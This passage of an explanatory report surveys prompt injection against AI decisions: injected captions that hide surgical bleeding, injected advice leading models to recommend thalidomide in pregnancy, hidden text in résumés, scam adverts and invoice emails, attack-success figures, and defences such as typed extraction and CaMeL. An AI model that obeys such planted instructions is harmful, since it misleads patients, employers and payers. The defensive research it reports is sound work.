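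Every image in that study showed a cancer, so it could not test for false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested for both missed bleeding and false alarms by adding false captions to surgical videos, ten with bleeding and ten without. Qwen 2.5-VL recognised the bleeding every time without a caption, but only 42% of the time when a caption denied it. On the videos without bleeding, its accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when a caption claimed there was some. Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best, with accuracy falling from 100% to 77% on the videos with bleeding and from 90% to 67% on those without. A surgeon can check a false report of bleeding by looking for it, but when the model is misled into missing real bleeding, its output gives her no reason to look.

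The patient gains nothing from attacks like these. Both teams suggest extortionists and hostile states as possible attackers. An attacker would need access to the images before the model processes them. That is harder than emailing an invoice, although Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive outside scans on unprotected discs.

Manipulated advice can reach a patient directly. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models, half of them with an injection. The injected text either was adapted to the patient's situation or cited invented studies and guidelines. The models recommended an unsafe or inappropriate treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one. In 75 of the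 injected conversations, the bad advice persisted at a later follow-up question. They then tested whether injections could make larger models recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five.

A pregnant woman would need a prescription for thalidomide, so a doctor or pharmacist could stop the mistake. The milder advice to take red ginseng is harder to catch, because anyone can buy it and put off seeing a doctor. The small models recommended ginseng in all 45 of the injected conversations designed to promote it, including to patients with rectal bleeding.

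The test of larger models assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had altered her message. That code could instead have rewritten the answer on her screen, so this attack may not be the most worrying one. The result matters more for planted text that reaches a model by other routes, such as a shared medical record.

### Who waits longer

If a patient with a sprained ankle moves from twentieth to first in an emergency queue, nineteen people wait one turn longer. Each delay is short and has no visible cause, but it could be serious for someone having a heart attack.

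The evidence on triage (sorting patients by urgency) mostly concerns ordinary errors, but these affect whether anyone would notice an attack. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) compared five models with human triage on a five-level scale. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the same level as human triage in 44.3% of cases. More than a third of its answers were wrong by exactly one level, so a manipulated answer that was wrong by one level would look like an ordinary error. Gemini 3 Flash put only 1.6% of patients in the most urgent level, where 16.8% belonged.

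A patient may be able to sway a model's recommendation without prompt injection, just by describing symptoms differently. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on over 6,000 clinical scenarios, varying the wording but not the medical facts. Changes in tone affected the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that models give too much weight to the patient's first complaint and make poor use of later evidence. Neither study tested deliberate manipulation, but together they suggest that exaggerating the opening complaint could raise a patient's priority, and that a nurse's later measurements could have difficulty correcting the error. The harm would then fall on patients who understate their symptoms, because they would wait behind those who exaggerate.

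### Records that pass their own checks

*Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses LLMs to turn an organisation's written policies into permissions that its computers enforce. The researchers planted 24 sentences in the documents. The system created the permission the attacker wanted in 16 cases, and a permission that the next stage would accept in 19. That stage compares each permission with the source document, so the planted permissions pass because the model copied them accurately from the document. Someone who knew the original policy could spot the extra sentence, but people who later rely on the permissions have no reason to suspect them. The harm may come months later, when someone opens a file they should not have access to.

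The record can also be false when the decision is right. In the surgical study, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, Qwen 2.5-VL gave the right verdict in 67% of runs but judged the flow correctly in only 57%, so in at least 10% of runs it reached the right verdict after misjudging the flow. With ten videos, this is only a handful of runs, and the surgeon would still have received the correct warning. But the notes would mislead a colleague who later used them to work out how the bleeding had developed, and a test that scored only verdicts would count these runs as successes.

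### When the queue fills up

A flood of submissions is primarily an attack on availability. Suppose the valve company's clerks can review 100 invoices a day and normally receive 80. If someone starts sending 70 junk invoices a day, each just over the $15,000 limit, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,000 after four working weeks.

The company notices this at once, but its response may do more damage than the flood. If the finance manager raises the limit to $30,000 to clear the backlog, the software approves invoices that a clerk used to check. If she leaves the limit alone, honest suppliers wait for their money. If the software approves anything that nobody has reviewed within 30 days, the attacker can get invoices approved just by waiting.

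Automated reporting has already reached volumes that no team of people could review. Google Search processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, about 160 a second, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many concerned pages that were not in Google's index at all. Most of the increase in requests came from one automated reporting service. This does not mean that Google's process broke down.

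### Why some failures produce no complaint

In the hiring example, the company rejects 980 people whether or not anyone cheats. With ten cheats, 975 of the rejected applicants are honest, and on average about five of them would otherwise have had an interview. A rejected honest applicant who blames manipulation therefore has roughly a one in 200 chance of being right, and cannot find out. Only the successful cheats know about the manipulation, and they have no reason to complain.

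People can be harmed by a wrong decision without knowing it was made. On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and an algorithm uses other volunteers' ratings to decide which notes to publish. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could suppress every helpful note with a particular slant while leaving other notes almost untouched. Readers wouldn't know a note was missing, and the system's overall statistics could look healthy. A small group may also be able to get bad notes published. In a simulation in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), twenty new accounts were enough to get about 70% of pending notes published.

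Even people who know that a decision went against them seldom challenge it. YouTube's automated system made more than a billion copyright claims in the second half of 2023, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. About two-thirds of those disputes succeeded. That rate can't be applied to all the claims, because people tend to dispute the claims they expect to beat, and a dispute also succeeds if the claimant fails to reply. But some uploaders who never disputed a claim would probably have won.

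A decision that comes without reasons is hard to contest. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* reports that the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a disabled account. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, the Board wrote that many commenters had never received an explanation and that many thought even their appeals had gone to a machine. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to comment, so the comments can't establish how common the problem is.

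Prominent victims get wrong decisions reversed more easily. In October 2026, Meta's automated security wrongly took down the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement during nationwide rallies, after an AI tool's rapid browsing accidentally set off the company's defences against bots. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) reported that the account was inaccessible for a little over an hour and that Meta publicly apologised. By contrast, Zayan Ahmed Rony, one of the activists in Dismislab's investigation, had a paid, verified account, which he briefly got back, then lost again along with his videos of the 2024 uprising.

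## How common are these attacks, and how often do they succeed?

Victims of manipulated decisions rarely complain, so researchers and security companies look for attempts by searching résumés, web pages and emails for planted text. An attempt succeeds only if it changes a decision or gets a model to act for the attacker, and even a successful attempt may cause no financial loss. For example, a fraudster could send 10,000 invoices with hidden instructions and get three past a model, but collect nothing because a clerk phoned the real supplier each time. The evidence on attempts is good in hiring and patchy elsewhere. There is much less evidence on successes and almost none on losses.

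### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The best count of attempts comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the recruiting-software company hireEZ. They searched 196,682 real résumés after hireEZ had removed names and contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant-tracking systems, which employers use to store applications, and went back to July 2019.

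The researchers built two detectors for text that a machine can extract but a person can't see. The faster one first uses fixed rules to find PDF text that is tiny, nearly the same colour as its background, or almost invisible once the page is rendered. An LLM then reads only those excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate a screening system or stray text left by a template. In the slower detector, a model compares an image of each page with the extracted text and identifies any text that doesn't appear in the image.

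Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching system. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Slower detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Weighting these results by group size, they estimated that 86% of the cheaper detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% for the slower one. They used the cheaper detector for the full count because it cost about $20 to run, while the slower one would have cost about $2,680. The cheaper detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03% of the total.

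The true share could be lower or higher than this, although Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the confirmed share drops to about 0.9%. But finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would be more than 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés. Among the résumés that both detectors processed, the true share could be from about 1.2% to about 4%.

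An 86% success rate also means that about one in seven flagged applicants had not hidden anything on purpose. Tianlong Chen, one of the study's researchers, cautions in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University news release, that other applicants may have unknowingly used templates that already contained hidden text. An employer who automatically rejected everyone the detector flagged would therefore reject some honest people.

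Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction to the model (90.5% in the matching system and 95.7% in the tracking systems), so nearly all of this was data injection. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, and some hid invented experience or requirements copied from the advert. Instruction injection appeared in only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400. Most of those combined several familiar tricks, and more than a quarter made only a simple appeal to be hired.

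None contained text optimised by an automated search. The detection method may partly explain this, because the cheaper detector keeps only text that an LLM classifies as attempted manipulation, and the LLM could misclassify optimised gibberish as a file conversion error.

Ordinary prompt-injection detectors are nearly useless here because there are few instructions to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. Two found only seven and five of the 100, because they look for commands. The third found 87 but also flagged almost all the honest résumés.

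### Is the practice growing?

The share of résumés with hidden text in the tracking systems stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching system, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

Yet the study's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and Kingery reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share could still have fallen from 1.5% to 1.0% over the same period, but only if the matching system received about ten times as many résumés overall. Staff who check flagged files will notice the rising number, but the share matters more to an honest applicant because it is the proportion of her competitors who are cheating.

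The figures from 2019 suggest that much of this has little to do with LLMs. Few employers used them for screening then, and some applicants may still have been using the older trick of hiding keywords for matching software. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 peak and that fear of detection caused the later decline. Both explanations are plausible, but the résumés alone can't confirm either.

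Surveys of job seekers' own behaviour suggest that far more than 1% have tried the trick. Both figures can be right, because the surveys count people and the detectors count documents. If one job seeker in five has ever hidden text, but did so in only one of every 20 applications, 1% of résumés will contain it. The wording of the survey question matters too. Someone who copied phrases from an advert into the visible part of a résumé might admit to having tricked an AI filter, but neither detector would or should flag that file. An employer's website may also strip out hidden text when it converts an upload, so the applicant may remember an attempt that no detector could find.

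### Web pages

Hidden instructions are much rarer on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. A review of the matches to remove tutorials and news stories on the subject left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

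By that measure, explicit instructions are almost 90 times as common in résumés as on web pages. The comparison is rough, because a list of known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages. A large difference still makes sense, because every résumé, unlike most web pages, goes to someone who is about to make a decision that matters to its author.

Few of the web injections are meant to win a favourable decision. Khodayari and colleagues classified 15,387 injections by purpose, including some from two other sources, and allowed each to have more than one purpose. The most common purpose was to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense (8,894 injections). Others were to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material (4,093) and to expose automated visitors (3,096). Only 1,521, about a tenth, were meant to improve how a model would treat a product,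 source or person, and 48 of those promoted a job candidate.

Employers use the technique too. Some include text in application forms that asks any AI reading it to reveal in its answer that it is an AI, which helps them spot applicants who used an agent to apply.

The page counts also overstate how many people are involved, since the 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 sites. The sites' own operators had written about 80% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of the pages from a year earlier, and about two-thirds of the copies they found already contained an injection.

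Researchers at Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They gave no underlying numbers, so it is unclear how common the injections were. Much of what they found was pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. They found few attempts to steal data, and these were crude, as were the attempts to delete files.

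Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at AI agents that can make payments (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across sites pointed to shared tools.

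The web case closest to an ordinary business decision is a scam page with hidden text aimed at AI systems that review adverts. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes the page, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks. The page sold "military glasses" at a fake discount, with made-up customer comments. Its hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advert to approve it, and falsely claimed that a compliance team had already done so. An ad platform that followed the text would have shown the scam to its users.

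Unit 42 calls this the first known real-world attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer, and says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a reviewer in actual use. Its researchers grade attacks by what the attacker intended, because defenders have little information about which ones succeed. A "high severity" label in their report therefore doesn't mean that the attack worked.

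### Emails and academic papers

Attackers who plant text in emails are often trying to influence the security filter, which decides whether to deliver the message. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security vendor Sublime Security, describe two phishing messages from 2026 that Sublime's filter caught. One contained an invisible copy of a shoe company's newsletter, and the other a scene from a romance novel. The attackers hoped that a filter assessing the whole message would find it mostly harmless.

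Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it contains no instructions and is closer to the hidden skill lists in résumés. They write that attacks with an explicit command to the model, the kind that makes headlines, account for less than 1% of what they see, though they don't give the total. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had been seeing was meant to get a verdict of "harmless" from an AI filter.

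Some messages combine padding with a command. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that StrongestLayer, another vendor, had analysed. The invoice contained hidden comments in several languages, probably to confuse the scanner, and an instruction to classify the email as harmless.

By October 2026, attackers were also targeting AI agents that read people's email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime observed on 22 October. The emails carried invoices for about $88,000 and typically went to a company's financial controller. They were written as if from the company's chief executive or co-founder, included a fake earlier conversation, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Invisible text contained instructions for any agent with access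 to the mailbox to forward the invoice to an accounts-payable address at the same company, where it would look as if the controller had seen it.

Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the message as an attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any agent forwarding the invoice or any company paying it.

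Barracuda, which also sells email protection, published a similar case that month. The message carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

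The number of emails containing hidden text would not be a reliable measure of prompt injection. In *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) of Microsoft report that phishers now use invisible characters to disguise suspicious words from filters. The characters became popular for hiding instructions to AI models, but these emails contain no such instructions.

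Barracuda, Sublime and StrongestLayer sell email security and choose which cases to publish, and striking cases help them win customers. Bertiger and Wescott's remark about explicit commands is more credible because it plays down a threat that their employer sells protection against. Microsoft, whose study of memory-planting buttons also counted attempts, sells email security too.

For peer review, the best-known figure comes from the journal Nature, which in July 2025 found 18 preprints containing hidden prompts meant to make an AI reviewer praise the paper. Preprints are papers posted publicly, often before peer review. The count doesn't show how common the tactic is, even though 18 is tiny beside the many thousands of preprints posted each month. Nature could find only prompts left in the public version, so it would have missed any that an author put only in the copy submitted to a conference.

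### How often models follow planted instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether real injections from the web work. They chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page to each model in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The attacker got one try per run and could not improve the wording, and the models had none of the additional safeguards that a finished product might have.

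The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, compared with 1.1% when the models could see the page's code, which shows that a passage is hidden. Extracting plain text from a résumé or invoice removes the same kind of clue.

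Models sometimes noticed an injection without resisting it. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are far below those in the hiring experiments, where Baxi and colleagues could often lift a weaker candidate to the top with one sentence. One likely reason is that many web injections instruct a model to do something absurd, such as print random numbers in the middle of a summary. A sentence planted in a résumé is meant to produce a high ranking, which the model might have given anyway. The web test doesn't show how often a planted sentence would change a rating or a payment.

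It also doesn't include adaptive attackers, who see how the model responds and revise the attack. Their success rate depends partly on how many tries they get. Anthropic has published such figures for its own models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing its tests of the model. Newer models have since replaced this one, but the figures show how much success rates depend on the test conditions.

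| Setting for Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacker's tries | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding task | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The same model could look perfectly safe or very unsafe, depending on its task and how long the attacker kept going. The screen test may have used as few as 14 scenarios, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14.

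Newer models appear to resist attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the older Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

A rate of 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts got through, which would make the model extremely resistant. It could also be the share of single attempts that got through, in which case an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. The interpretation also depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were on, since they made a difference of more than 20 percentage points for Opus 4.6.

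Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the finished product may resist more attacks than these results suggest.

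All these figures come from one developer testing its own models, so they can't be used to rank Claude against GPT or Gemini. The tests also covered agents that write code or operate a computer, and an attack counted as successful when the agent followed a planted instruction. More than 90% of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés contained no instruction, so the best published success rates don't cover the most common kind of attempt.

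### What a low success rate means after many tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With a 1% chance per try, it grows as follows.

| Tries | Example | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One application to one employer | 1% |
| 12 | A supplier's monthly invoices for a year | 11% |
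| 100 | An email sent to 100 companies | 63% |
| 500 | An automated attack on an open web form | 99.3% |

An applicant usually gets one try at a particular job, so a 1% chance of success may not be worth the risk of getting caught. But an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year, 1% of which contain an attack, faces 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the employer has about a 63% chance of making at least one manipulated decision that year.

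The attempts may not be independent, as with the ten cheats competing for interviews. If all 100 applicants copy the same hidden sentence and the employer's model always reacts to it in the same way, the chance of at least one manipulated decision falls from 63% to 1%, but if the sentence works, all 100 decisions are manipulated. A job seeker who sends one résumé to 100 employers is in a similar position if they all use the same screening product.

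The formula overestimated the attacker's success against Claude Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per try, independent attempts would have an over 99% chance of at least one success after 24 tries, but in the test the attacker had reached just 78.6% after 200. The attack probably worked quickly in some scenarios and failed every time in others, where extra tries achieved little. The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and the hundredth try may be much more likely to work than the first.

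A company can also limit the number of tries by noticing the failures. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and the company spots one failed try in ten and then blocks the sender for good. Even an attacker with unlimited patience now succeeds only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

of the time, instead of almost certainly. This depends on the block holding. Someone who can open a new email account after each one gets to start again, whereas a supplier with a contract and a registered bank account can't easily do that.

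### Losses

Prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims as of May 2026, according to Darktrace's French-language post *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). Darktrace sells email security, so it has little reason to understate the number. The May 2026 theft from Grok's wallet is one of the few cases with a dollar figure, and most of that money reportedly came back.

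Losses may be more common than the short list of confirmed victims suggests. Suppose a company pays one of the $88,000 invoices from the October campaign. The visible email was meant to fool the controller, and the hidden text to get an agent to pass the invoice on. Unless someone examines the raw message and the agent's logs, the company will record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, and the statistics won't include the agent's part in it.

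Nobody has measured the losses in hiring. Zhang and colleagues had no data on which applicants got interviews or jobs, and they chose not to test the hidden text on live screening systems because that could have harmed real applicants. Kingery says that people make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ. The hidden text in the 2,030 flagged résumés may have helped some applicants get interviews and led recruiters who found it to turn others down.

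## Can a workflow be built so that its inputs cannot change its rules?

A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks will probably fail against someone who can try 500 times. The valve company avoids this problem for its payment threshold by having ordinary program code apply it. It can't do the same when choosing the best applicant, because a model has to read the applicants' own words. How well a company can protect its rules therefore depends on how much of each decision it can move out of the model.

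### Lowering the odds

Before the model reads a document, software can delete text that doesn't show on the page or convert the page to an image. Both methods also remove some legitimate hidden content, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Removing visible instructions requires another model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, which receives the user's request along with the untrusted text and is meant to remove only the attack. This is hard to do on an invoice, where "pay within 30 days" is a legitimate instruction.

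Marking leaves the text in place but makes its origin more obvious to the model. Spotlighting labels or encodes all outside text, and sandwich prompting repeats the company's task after the document. Both add only a few words, and David C notes that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder. But marking still depends on the model following the marks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on simulated banking tasks. Without any defence, both resisted every attack. With spotlighting, one of them made the attacker's payment in two of 20 runs. That difference could be chance, but it is not evidence that spotlighting helped.

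Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini, using the order system, developer, user, tool. They define the ranking precisely. Let *S* be the set of responses still allowed, which starts as every possible response, and let $A_r$ be the responses that role *r* would accept. Working down from the highest role, the model narrows *S* to

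$$S \cap A_r, \quad \text{provided that } S \cap A_r \neq \varnothing.$$

If the two sets don't overlap, *S* stays the same. A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one. In training, an attacking model wrote conflicting messages, tried them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program checked whether each answer followed the higher-ranked instruction. Against human attackers who adapted to its responses, GPT-5-Mini's rate of following the ranking rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its science and maths scores barely changed, but its answers were preferred to an older model's slightly less often than before.

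Nearly 12% of those attacks still worked. The formula also permits some attacks on business decisions. If a company asks for a score from 1 to 10 and a résumé contains an instruction to give a 10, a score of 10 satisfies both, so the formula alone would have the model follow the résumé's instruction. The company has to add a rule that only evidence may affect the score, and the model then has to determine whether a 10 came from the evidence or from the instruction. The ranking also doesn't protect a company that pastes the résumé into its own message, because the résumé then has that message's rank.

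Detectors are separate classifiers that flag attacks before the main model acts. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors need an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose ten of 10,000 invoices contain an injection, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of clean invoices. It will flag nine attacks and about 100 clean invoices, and the tenth attack will reach a model that still has all its permissions.

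None of these measures is guaranteed to work, and good test results can mislead. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, by adapting to each one.

### Typed extraction

David C recommends that when an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a principle taken from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails an invoice can't make payments, so a model reading the invoice shouldn't be able to either. In 2023, Willison had proposed a way to do this called the dual-LLM pattern. One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

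The model with tools often needs to know what the document contains, so typed extraction passes it a little information. Jacob and colleagues allow only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence from the document, so an instruction can't pass from one model to the other.

They tried it on three agents. The shopping agent's quarantined reader gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The buying model received only the medians. The calendar agent received meeting times from a fixed set of slots. The bug-fixing agent received categories and line numbers instead of a written bug report.

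| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence barely reduced performance where a few numbers could replace the text. The bug fixer had a third fewer successes, because a programmer often needs the explanation in a bug report. Jacob and colleagues also had to experiment a lot to find fields that worked for the bug fixer.

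Measuring the security in bits can make it look even better. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports through a quarantined reader whose only output is one of three preset words, so each report can pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. An invoice amount between $0 and $14,999.99 has 1.5 million possible values, or about 20.5 bits, but an approval takes only one bit. Fixed fields limit a document to outcomes the designer provided for, but the document's author can still aim for the most profitable of them.

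### Policy checks and labelled data

A policy check is a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model, such as paying only accounts in the supplier register. No wording in a document can override it, but it can also block honest exceptions. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

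Code can't determine where a value came from by checking the value alone. A payment of $14,200 looks the same whether the figure comes from the purchase order or from a stranger's email. Information-flow control solves this by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying it along as the data moves. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality labels, which keep secrets from people who shouldn't have them, and integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. Decision integrity depends mainly on integrity labels.

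Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced in 2025, combines these labels with the dual-LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with an agent that must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes the whole plan as a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
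2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model without tools reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records its source and who may read it. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

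Suppose someone posts an instruction in the channel to forward Bob's files to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong address. The plan has no step for forwarding files and nobody can add one, a property called control-flow integrity. The policy has to catch the wrong address separately. A policy that rejects every address from an untrusted source will catch it, but will also reject Bob's real address, which came from the same channel.

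CaMeL's test results show that dilemma. The usual benchmark, AgentDojo, gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of ordinary tasks, and a few attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any completed run, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of tasks with either model. *SecureClaw* (2026) found similar results across the whole benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both teams were testing a competitor to their own system, so a company that tuned CaMeL's policies to its business might do better.

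Garby and colleagues also separated the plan's contribution from that of the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the plan would never contain, so the fixed plan alone should defeat about two-thirds of the attacks. The one exception was a task to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained, which let the file's author control the program's actions again.

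### Repairs and new holes in 2026

CaMeL adds labels only on the lines of a plan that actually run, and Garby and colleagues showed how information can slip past. Suppose a plan first sets "delivery confirmed" to yes, and changes it to no only if the invoice admits that goods are missing. A dishonest invoice admits nothing, so the change never runs. The "yes" keeps its trusted label even though the invoice determined it. (Their own example leaks a secret bank balance, but a label for trust should fail in the same way.)

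Their replacement is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted data can't influence trusted results except where the program allows it with an "endorse" command, which an auditor can find and question. An agent written in this language completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks worked.

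Both successes used the same attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent followed the user's instructions but acted on forged evidence. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was also of this kind. The other counted as a success only because of a quirk in the benchmark's scoring. The same quirk explains the only successful attack on a rival design in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), where the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel.

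A more practical weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept the instruction away from their planning models. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treats such messages as requests from its user, so the agent emailed the outsider.

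They call this boundary laundering, and they fix it by splitting each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions and can't include anything derived from a tool's output. The other contains sealed values that the receiving agent's planning model can pass along but not read. In tests on five models, attacks worked 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the fix. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

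An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs without changing the plan itself. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan has to provide in advance for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. An attacker who put a fake cookie notice inside an advert could get the agent to make a click already included in the plan and land on a malicious site. The design also kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

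Nikolaou and colleagues check a plan before it runs. Their software examines every path through the plan and can enforce a rule such as

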